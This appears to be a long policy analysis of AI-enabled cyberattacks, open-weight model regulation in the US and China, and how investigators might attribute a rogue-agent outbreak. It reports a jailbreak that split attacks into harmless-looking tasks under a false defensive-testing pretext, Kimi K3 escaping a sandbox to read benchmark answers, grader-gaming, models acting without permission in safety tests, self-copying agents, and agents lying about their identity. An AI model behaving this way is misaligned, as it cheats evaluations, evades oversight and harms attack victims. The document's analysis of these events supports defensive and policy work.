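In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, to write parts of its attack code while it ran. ESET had not seen it in any real attack and thought it might be a demonstration or unfinished work.

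Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built the ransomware to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies the prototype as the work of the university's engineering school. ESET updated its announcement on 3 September, after the researchers got in touch, but maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is fair as a description of the technique. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classed the prototype as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly cause harm, because nobody had reported any harm from it.

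The model's American origin played almost no part in the reaction. ESET named OpenAI once in its technical account, as the developer, and drew no conclusion from this. The summary at the top of its press release mentioned only a "freely available language model". Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* named OpenAI, but its headline was about the advantage of running a model locally, where no provider can track requests.

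This lack of interest makes sense because the program harmed nobody and turned out to be the work of academics in New York. If the same samples had called Alibaba's Qwen, some American officials, already suspicious of Chinese models, would probably have mentioned it. This is a guess, and comparing a harmless American case with an imagined Chinese one cannot show how much nationality matters when people get hurt.

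ESET could identify the model PromptLock used from samples of the program, but it learned who had written the program only when they came forward. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim had a long record of what the agents did but could not tell which model they ran on. An open-weight model may therefore be easier to identify than a closed one if its name or weights are on the infected machines, even while the operator remains unknown. For days or months, the model's country of origin could be the only solid fact governments have.

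### American policy on open weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open models. It argued that such models had strategic value because they could become global standards, but it left each developer to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month.

A year later the emphasis on competition was stronger. Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post alongside it. According to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished that month, he wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI because it would make up much of the world's AI use. He complained that American developers faced restrictions on training data that their foreign rivals did not, and asked Washington to remove those restrictions.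 Nvidia also released an open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, that week. It opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which the administration had floated. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, regardless of who trained them.

The administration's voluntary safety reviews reportedly leave out open models, so they cover closed models, whose mistakes are easier to correct. An open-weight developer has to find any dangerous ability before release. The outside auditors in September's voluntary accord can examine a model before its weights are released, but they cannot track the copies afterwards.

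The case for restricting open weights is that users can easily remove the safeguards and nobody can take the weights back after release. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. That experiment used both open and closed models, and Gomes concludes that restricting open weights would not fix the weakness. It would indeed remain in any closed model that customers can retrain, but the provider keeps the retrained version on its own servers and can delete it.

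Gomes mainly argues that restriction pushes people towards places where nobody is watching. If countries without large computing resources cannot download good models legally, they will turn to smuggled chips, informal channels or foreign providers. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people evading rules, but neither is about open weights, and evasion does not prove that a rule had no effect. Gomes would permit wide release and put the controls in the hardware, so that chips could report what kind of work they were doing.

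Commey models how long withholding an AI model would delay skilled attackers and defenders. Each group finds a substitute after a random wait. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey starts by assuming that λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers, who can steal or copy what they need, and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack a substitute. Releasing the weights would therefore help defenders more, provided that both groups found the model equally useful.

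Opportunistic attackers, a third group, complicate this result. They have little skill and almost no other source, so their λ is close to zero and a release gives them nearly the whole benefit. Whether release is wise then depends on how much damage they do with it. Commey chose his rates for illustration rather than measuring them. In his simulations, each of the four release policies he compares is best under some assumptions.

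His model is least suited to assessing harms like an outbreak. A single opportunist could start one, and the damage could continue after that person had lost interest or been arrested. Commey includes a one-time loss to account for the fact that nobody can recall the copies, but the user has to supply the figure. Someone who thinks an outbreak is likely and severe will enter a large number and conclude that developers should withhold the weights.

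One of the four policies is a compromise that gives selected defenders the model first and everyone else later. Early access helps only if the defenders have their protections working before the public release and before skilled attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need six months on average to prepare and the head start also lasts six months. With Commey's rate for attackers, a given defender has about a 52 per cent chance of being ready in time. A longer head start raises that chance, but never above 68 per cent, because attackers keep finding substitutes in the meantime.

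Other supporters of open models point to the conduct of closed ones. KrASIA mentions a UK AISI report of 4 August 2026, which counted 19 occasions during safety tests when Mythos 5 (an Anthropic model) or GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people or organisations without permission. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that open weights let defenders study and adapt a strong model without being blocked by a company's filters, as Hugging Face did in July. Both points are sound, but they do not show that an open-weight model would be easier to stop once it was spreading. Eugene Lee, an engineer in Hong Kong, suggested supporting American open models while controlling only the most dangerous frontier capabilities. Such a rule would not restrict most releases, but somebody would still have to decide which capabilities it covered before the weights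 were public.

### If an outbreak ran on American open weights

If agents running on gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer began copying themselves across the internet, investigators who found the weights on an infected machine could identify the model by comparing them with the published files, perhaps within a day if nobody had altered it much. OpenAI or Meta could help analyse the agents' behaviour, but they couldn't switch the agents off and wouldn't have logs showing who started them.

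Finding the operator would take longer. American investigators took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, even though they could match its tools and infrastructure to earlier attacks. An agent that writes new code for each machine would leave less such evidence. In the meantime, Beijing could blame the model's release, as China Daily blamed the NSA within five days in 2017. The accusation would be stronger this time because an American company had deliberately published the weights and the American government had left such models out of its safety reviews.

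Beijing would also find it awkward to argue that a country is responsible for whatever strangers do with its published weights, because it would then have to accept responsibility for Qwen and GLM. Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, and Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in July 2026. Chinese officials would more likely criticise the missing safety review, or American complaints about Chinese models, than openness itself.

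Washington would have good reason to blame whoever launched the agents, just as it blamed the attackers for WannaCry. That would protect the developer and the policy of encouraging open models. If the operator worked for a rival state, attention would shift to that state and the pressure would be towards racing. If the operator was a lone American criminal, there would be a prosecution and perhaps a debate about safeguards. The approach fails if there was no malicious operator, for example because the agents escaped from a hobbyist's computer or a company's test. Officials could then blame the careless person if they could find them. Otherwise, the only identifiable decision left to criticise would be the developer's choice to publish the weights.

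The first American restriction would probably resemble the 2017 charter. After an outbreak on an open model, it would be hard to keep exempting such models from safety reviews, and reviewing future releases would be a small burden on the government. A full stop to American releases is less likely, because it would do little on its own to prevent the next outbreak. The weights already published would remain available, as would stronger Chinese models. Many in Washington would also find Zuckerberg's argument about leadership more persuasive if American developers were about to leave open models to Chinese developers.

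The same facts support joint limits, because each country's restrictions on open weights would achieve much more if the other adopted them too. Both would remain exposed to whatever either had already released. Li made a similar case after WannaCry without result, but in 2017 China suffered badly while the United States mostly watched other countries' hospitals struggle. American officials would be under much more pressure to take up such a proposal if their own hospitals had been hit too.

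## A Chinese open-weight model: Kimi K3 and the proposed American ban, 2026

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers. Within a day, K3 took the top spot on a widely watched coding leaderboard from Anthropic's Fable 5, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nobody has reported a rogue agent spreading on K3. The American reaction is still informative because officials had to decide how to treat a strong Chinese model that nobody could withdraw, and most took a position before it had harmed anyone.

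### How capable K3 was

K3's early scores probably overstated its ability. Its coding results were close to those of GPT-5.6 and Mythos, but LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, on nearly all of LatchBio's own biology tests. K3 also kept mentioning a "grader" in its reasoning, even when there was none, and put a lot of effort into guessing what the test's author wanted.

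The best evidence on K3's hacking ability is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American governments' testing centres published on 23 July. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

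The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

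One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Even a low rate could be enough for an outbreak, since whoever runs the agents can start many attempts. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Real networks would be harder to attack, though. The simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers had built in a path for the attacker, and the evaluators gave K3 its initial access. The evaluators did not ask K3 to copy itself.

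K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results cannot be used to compare the companies' safeguards. Better safeguards on K3 would have given only limited protection, since users could have removed them with further training.

The two governments published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and neither had authority to stop the release. Moonshot released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

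K3's size would slow an outbreak. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Very few of the machines an agent broke into could run a copy. Agents spreading from machine to machine would more likely use a model like Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which is about a hundredth of the size and has already copied itself in tests. K3 could still direct an attack from a few powerful servers, rented or hijacked.

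### The sandbox escape

On 6 August Frontier Security, an American research company, announced that K3 had got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's report. Frontier was testing K3's defensive skills in the sandbox, which was built with UK AISI's software. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed a few sites that supply software packages and the code-sharing site GitHub. K3 checked its connection, noticed that GitHub worked, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the answer.

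Frontier was running the test with software that UK AISI had developed, and the gap was in the list of permitted sites. Some news reports made this sound like a failure at the institute. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* describes the environment as the institute's own.

K3 did not attack anyone, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had escaped from tests that summer. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, still argued that K3 was more worrying, because the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards, while K3 was already public without comparable guardrails. He called it "a very good hacking model", according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). That claim goes further than his company's finding, since downloading an answer from a public website takes no hacking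 skill. The two governments had measured K3's hacking skill and placed it well behind the best American models. The finding does show that K3 would take a shortcut its testers had not intended, as OpenAI's agents had in July.

Some coverage treated the escape lightly. ChinaTechNews' *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) compares the American models to burglars and K3 to a student who finds the exam answers on a table. But Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the episode fed into an argument about whether to regulate open models more tightly. After the Hugging Face breach, senators and reporters had mostly asked what OpenAI had done wrong. The difference in reaction may have little to do with nationality, since Moonshot, unlike OpenAI, could not restrict access to its model.

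### What Washington did about Chinese models

American officials had threatened sanctions against Moonshot two weeks before Frontier's announcement, so the escape cannot have been the reason for the threat. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of training K3 on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China, and of copying American models by distillation. Moonshot had not responded to either charge when Business Standard reported them in August. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open models built by unauthorised distillation. Both companies sell closed models that compete with K3, so they had both a commercial and a security interest in such a rule.

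A general ban on Chinese open-weight models remained a proposal. Zhou wrote on 15 October in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the government had not put the companies behind them on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. A ban had evidently not taken effect by late November, when the models were still "widely used" across the American economy, according to a congressional report that Uren describes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026).

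The government did act against one developer's products. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's models, and outside services that use them, from their systems. The department said it was worried that sensitive data could end up in China (The Korea Times, *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, 2026). The same day, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets, but that case did not involve Moonshot.

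On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Suppliers now need permission to sell such chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". K3 may have had little to do with the rule, which Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, attributed to a controversy surrounding Nvidia's former chief executive.

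Moolenaar's committee and the Republicans on the House homeland security committee then released the report that Uren describes. They had questioned the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) about their use of Chinese models. The report recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but also building up American open-weight models so that companies have an alternative.

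One argument for restrictions is that the Chinese models are less secure. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which they were far easier than American models to hijack or to manipulate into breaking their safety rules. Several also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. These flaws would matter in an outbreak, since an agent that is easy to hijack could go rogue on a stranger's instructions. The congressional report made a weaker case, warning that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren objected that this is probably true of any AI system.

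The committees also worried that American companies would come to depend on China. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren considers this commercial threat more serious than the security one. An outbreak of rogue agents would give people who worry about the commercial threat a much stronger argument, even though the two are unrelated.

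The companies replied that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. An American model can cost up to 30 times as much as a Chinese one for the same amount of text. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility", and DoorDash said it treated everything a model produced as untrusted and checked the model's files before using them. A ban would hurt small companies most. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

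American technology companies mostly defended open weights without defending China. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argued that American AI leadership would depend on building a strong open ecosystem, not on any one frontier model. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* went further and called policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to that leadership. Both accept that the United States should try to stay ahead, but differ from supporters of restrictions on how to do it.

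Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, rejected the focus on nationality. She told Semafor that the important question for safety is "who owns and operates" the server that a model runs on. Her argument works well against the fear that American data will leak to China, because a company that runs DeepSeek on its own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. It works less well against the fear of an outbreak, in which the server's owner may be a victim who doesn't know the model is there.

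### Beijing's position on open weights

In a speech in Shanghai the day after K3's release, Xi Jinping supported both openness and control. He urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. "Control" means more in Chinese politics than keeping AI from going rogue, but Webster thinks it includes that too, and he reads the speech as a sign that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control.

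Reuters reported on 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring their public release. The meeting took place before K3 came out and before anybody had heard of the Hugging Face breach, so neither can have prompted it.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so he infers that officials did not consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. He suggests that open models bring Chinese developers attention, investment and talent, undercut expensive American competitors, and suit companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. He also suggests that officials probably don't expect dissidents to gain much from open models, since running the best ones can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the authorities watch the Chinese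 internet closely.

Being behind may also make officials more relaxed. Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in unexpected ways, the Americans will probably find out first. Beijing would then have perhaps six months to block its own developers' next releases. This would work only if American companies disclosed their accidents promptly, as OpenAI did in July once it had traced the attack. It would not help if the accident began with a model that China had already released.

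Webster thinks Beijing could change its mind if China faced a serious cyber threat, if a model were shown to be capable of helping someone develop a biological weapon, or if a Chinese model's involvement in a catastrophe damaged China's reputation. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to him that a major incident might lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases but allow the rest.

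On 16 October, without waiting for a catastrophe, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models. The draft covers any model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. K3 exceeds the limit on parameters, but the restriction would not apply to weights that are already public, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

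The draft also required companies to register such exports immediately, before the rules were final. The registration form included a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover publishing weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The public could comment until 15 November, and the rules were still a proposal on 17 November.

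In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. Separate parts of the draft deal with security and include a proposed export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The motive matters little for the risk of an outbreak, because a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers to protect a trade secret can also switch the model off.

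Analysts disagreed about how far Beijing would go. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had predicted that China's most powerful models would not remain free to download. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the draft as a potential shift away from openness. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thought that Beijing was only making clear that it could cut off the supply. The draft supports her more cautious reading so far, because officials could still approve every release under a licensing system.

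Chinese developers had meanwhile become more careful. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had made similar reductions to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. It had also withheld the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in the year, which Webster thought was probably for business reasons, but it resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. The November decision may therefore be temporary.

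### If an outbreak ran on Chinese open weights

The following scenario is inference, since nothing like it has happened. Suppose agents running on a Qwen or Kimi model spread through American companies and hospitals. Investigators find the weights within days, but nobody knows who started the agents. Officials in Washington could use several measures they had already adopted or debated for other reasons.

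| Measure | What it could stop | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Lawful use and hosting in the United States | Copies on infected machines and copies abroad |
| Putting the developer on the Entity List | Unlicensed American supplies to the developer | Every published copy |
| Removing the model from federal systems | Use by government agencies and their suppliers | Everything outside government |
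| Limits on remote chip access | Some training of future Chinese models | Agents that use chips already installed elsewhere |
| Chinese licences for releasing weights | New and stronger public models | Every version already public |

A ban would be the most tempting choice because officials could announce it quickly, explain it easily, and name a foreign culprit when they had no other. But it would not end the outbreak, because the agents and whoever had launched them would ignore it. The companies that obeyed it would mostly be ones like DoorDash, which knew which models they were running and had precautions in place.

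The ban could also make the response worse. Defenders might lose models they were using to investigate, unless the government exempted them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way in July. Officials would have to decide what counts as Chinese. American programmers use a coding model that Anysphere, an American company, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A general ban modeled on the DeepSeek order, which covers outside services developed with DeepSeek's models, would include Anysphere's product.

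Other responses, such as fixing the flaws that the agents exploit and cutting off their computing power, would work wherever the model came from. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In an outbreak, one chokepoint might be the companies that rent out graphics processors, because an agent running a large model needs a lot of them. Many of these companies are American and others are Chinese, so each government would want the other's cloud providers to look for rogue agents among their customers.

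Beijing could deny that the model was Chinese, but comparing it with the published weights would probably show that it was. Officials could more plausibly say that somebody had altered the model, which might well be true since many people modify Chinese models.

Blaming the operator would be Beijing's best defence. Chinese officials could borrow Sacks's argument that whoever runs the server is responsible, and point out that American companies use the same models safely every day. This defence would fail if the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory or from hackers working for the Chinese state. Beijing might not know at first whether they had, so an early and confident denial would be risky.

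Beijing could also stop new releases, having done most of the preparation in its October draft. Doing so during the crisis might look like an admission of guilt, but officials could truthfully say that they had proposed the controls earlier. Beijing would therefore most likely blame the operator in public and quietly withhold licences for the next models. It would have a stronger reason to do so if Chinese hospitals were also infected, as they were by WannaCry.

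In that case, the two governments might adopt compatible policies while accusing each other. China would release fewer open-weight models, as Washington would want. This would be restraint by China but not a joint limit, because neither government would have made its decision conditional on the other's. Chinese developers could also keep improving their closed models as fast as before.

### Would blame feed a race?

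The reaction to K3 supports the prediction that Washington would treat an outbreak on a Chinese model as part of a contest with China. Washington had already threatened sanctions when the only known accusations against the model concerned American chip rules and American companies. But it is hard to tell from this evidence how much stronger the reaction would be if a Chinese model were also blamed for a safety failure. The DeepSeek order, the chip rule and the congressional report all came after K3's escape from the sandbox, and their main stated concerns were data, chips and dependence. An outbreak would give officials a new reason for measures that many of them already wanted.

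Most of these measures are also meant to hold China back, which is different from speeding up at home. In theory, holding China back could even make restraint easier. Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, tested this argument by asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian attributes this to an anxiety about China that persists even though evaluations keep finding Chinese models months behind.

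If Qian is right, an outbreak would encourage racing mainly by making China look stronger. Americans would see a Chinese model defeating American defences and conclude that the American lead was smaller than they had inferred from benchmarks. That conclusion could easily be wrong, because a model's ability to spread depends on access to its weights as well as on its skill.

Some evidence weighs against a simple link between Chinese competition and faster American development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the weeks after K3's release, when Chinese competition was widely reported, but they did so because of accidents or dangerous abilities in their own models. An accident with a Chinese model would not give them the same reason to stop, and their executives would find it harder to justify a pause to officials demanding American AI to defend against the outbreak. The pressure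 for restraint would fall first on Alibaba or Moonshot, and on the ministry that decides whether they may publish their next model.

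## Attacks whose operator and model came from different countries

When an attack's operator and the model's developer come from different countries, the victim could blame either country. This happened twice in 2025. One attack used Claude, a closed American model, and Anthropic said that the operator worked for the Chinese state. The other used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help steal documents from the Ukrainian government, and Ukraine suspected Russia. People directed both attacks and the software did not spread by itself, so neither was an outbreak.

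### GTG-1002: an American model and a Chinese operator

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, by a group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company.

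Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from scanning a target to exploring it from the inside, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

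Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it did not explain how it had identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Anthropic may have had good evidence in its account records, but outsiders could not check it.

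Some of the criticism was aimed at Anthropic. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes independent researchers who doubted that agents of the time could do what Anthropic claimed and pointed to the low success rate. The breach of Hugging Face eight months later made their doubt about the agents' abilities much harder to maintain, though it does not prove that Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 was accurate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who wanted "regulatory capture" of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His complaint does not fit this case well because the hackers had used a closed model.

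In its report, Anthropic called on the industry to share information about threats, improve detection and strengthen safeguards. It asked nothing of the Chinese government. It also argued that developers should keep building models that hackers could misuse like this, because defenders need the same abilities. Anthropic therefore treated a suspected Chinese operator's misuse of an American model as a reason to improve safeguards, but not to slow development.

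### LameHug: a Chinese model, an American host and a Russian operator

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LameHug. When opened, it gathered information about the computer, searched for documents and sent them to the attackers. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) reports that LameHug got the commands for these steps from Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's online service.

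LameHug was much less autonomous than the agents in GTG-1002. The program contained prewritten descriptions of what the attackers wanted, and Qwen only turned them into commands. The attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords. Nobody knows how much they stole. The security company Cato Networks found few attempts to avoid detection and thought the attackers were trying out a new technique on Ukraine.

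SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, links the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. The notice mentions a language model but not Qwen, Alibaba, Hugging Face or China. MITRE, an American research organisation, also lists LameHug among APT28's tools. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Alibaba and Hugging Face as the system's alleged developers and APT28 as the party that deployed it.

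Although Qwen is an open-weight model, Hugging Face could have cut off this use of it by cancelling the tokens. But the hackers could then have moved to another host or run Qwen on their own machines.

### Why the operator got the blame

In both attacks, the model's identity was more certain than the operator's. Anthropic knew that the agents in GTG-1002 ran on Claude, and LameHug's code specified Qwen. Even so, Anthropic and Ukraine blamed the suspected operators instead of focusing on the models. This suggests that a credible human culprit draws blame away from the model's country of origin.

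Two cases are too few to show that accusers generally blame the operator rather than the model's developer, especially as both accusers had other reasons to do so. Anthropic had built the model used in GTG-1002, and Ukraine was at war with Russia. LameHug's victims were also outside the rivalry between the United States and China. If it had stolen documents from American agencies, US officials would probably have said more about Alibaba. Both attacks did limited damage, so neither put a government under much pressure to ban or restrict anything.

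An outbreak could have no operator, or one whom nobody can find. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence requires an adversary who can recognise a threat, weigh the consequences and change course, so sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have no effect on an AI system that nobody controls. They also warn that AI could make attacks so hard to trace that attackers would expect to get away with them.

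Their advice includes studying rogue AI on machines with no outside connection and preparing response teams before an escape happens. These steps would help contain an outbreak, but they would not give officials anyone to hold responsible, and the argument could easily return to the developer and the model's origin. Crisis exercises give some evidence of how officials behave when they do not know who the culprit is.

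### Provider logs

Logs are the best evidence when a model runs on a company's servers. The company can compare the requests it received with the times and commands in the victim's records. OpenAI's records resolved the question in the Hugging Face breach, and the volume of activity on Claude led Anthropic to GTG-1002. A host such as Hugging Face may also have useful records of an open-weight model, but no company will have such records if the operator runs the model privately.

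Investigators can sometimes identify the model because the operator makes a mistake, but they cannot rely on this. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

Fine-tuning a closed model, which means training it further on new examples, does little to weaken the provider's logs as evidence, because the altered version stays on the provider's servers and the provider knows which customer made it. Distillation makes an attack harder to trace. It trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, and the student then runs somewhere else. The teacher's developer might have logs of the questions the teacher answered during that training, but would have none of an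 attack by the student months later.

### Recovered weights

If agents have copied an open-weight model to a victim's computer, investigators can compare the files with those its developer published. They would first calculate a checksum, a short code that depends on every part of a file. A match would identify an exact copy within minutes. Any change to the weights, even compression to save memory, alters the checksum.

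Investigators can then compare the weights, which are billions of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes these numbers only a little, so a modified Qwen would still be much closer to the original than to a model that another company had trained from scratch. Heavier retraining would weaken the resemblance, and an operator could hide it from a simple comparison by reordering parts of the network without changing its answers. Even a clear match would show only which model the operator started from, not who altered it or when.

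Distillation trains one model on another model's answers without copying that model's weights. If a company trained Qwen on answers from GPT, the resulting model's weights would still resemble Qwen's and would not match any of OpenAI's.

### Statistical fingerprints

When investigators have neither logs nor weights, they can study how the agents behave. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services, known as honeypots, and had 15 models attack them. One honeypot appeared to hold passwords for electricity substations. To obtain them, an agent had to state which model it ran on and write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, which gave the researchers a sample of its writing.

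Agents often gave several names, so the researchers took the first valid one that was not on a list of names agents commonly borrow. This rule identified the right model in 84 to 90% of attacks, depending on the honeypot.

The researchers broke the writing into strings of two to five characters and gave more weight to the distinctive ones. They averaged the results over everything an agent wrote to get a fingerprint, *f*. Each known model *m* had a template, *T<sub>m</sub>*, the average fingerprint from its earlier attacks. The researchers subtracted the overall average, *μ*, from both and chose the model with the highest cos(*f* − *μ*, *T<sub>m</sub>* − *μ*). This value is highest when an agent's writing differs from the average in the same way as a known model's.

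On the two honeypots that collected writing, this method alone identified the right model 45% and 54% of the time. Random guessing among 15 models would succeed about 7% of the time. Accuracy on the first honeypot fell to 36% when the agents were given a kind of task the classifier had not seen. Accuracy rose to 90–92% when the stated name was used where it was valid and the writing was used otherwise.

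A hostile operator would tell the agents to lie about which model they were, so the researchers tested that instruction with six of the models. The agents gave the false name in 92% of attacks. Accuracy in identifying the model fell from 95% to 8% when based on the names the agents gave, but only from 81% to 77% when based on their writing. The 77% is probably optimistic, because the classifier already had examples from all six models and was only 54% accurate across all 15 models on the same honeypot.

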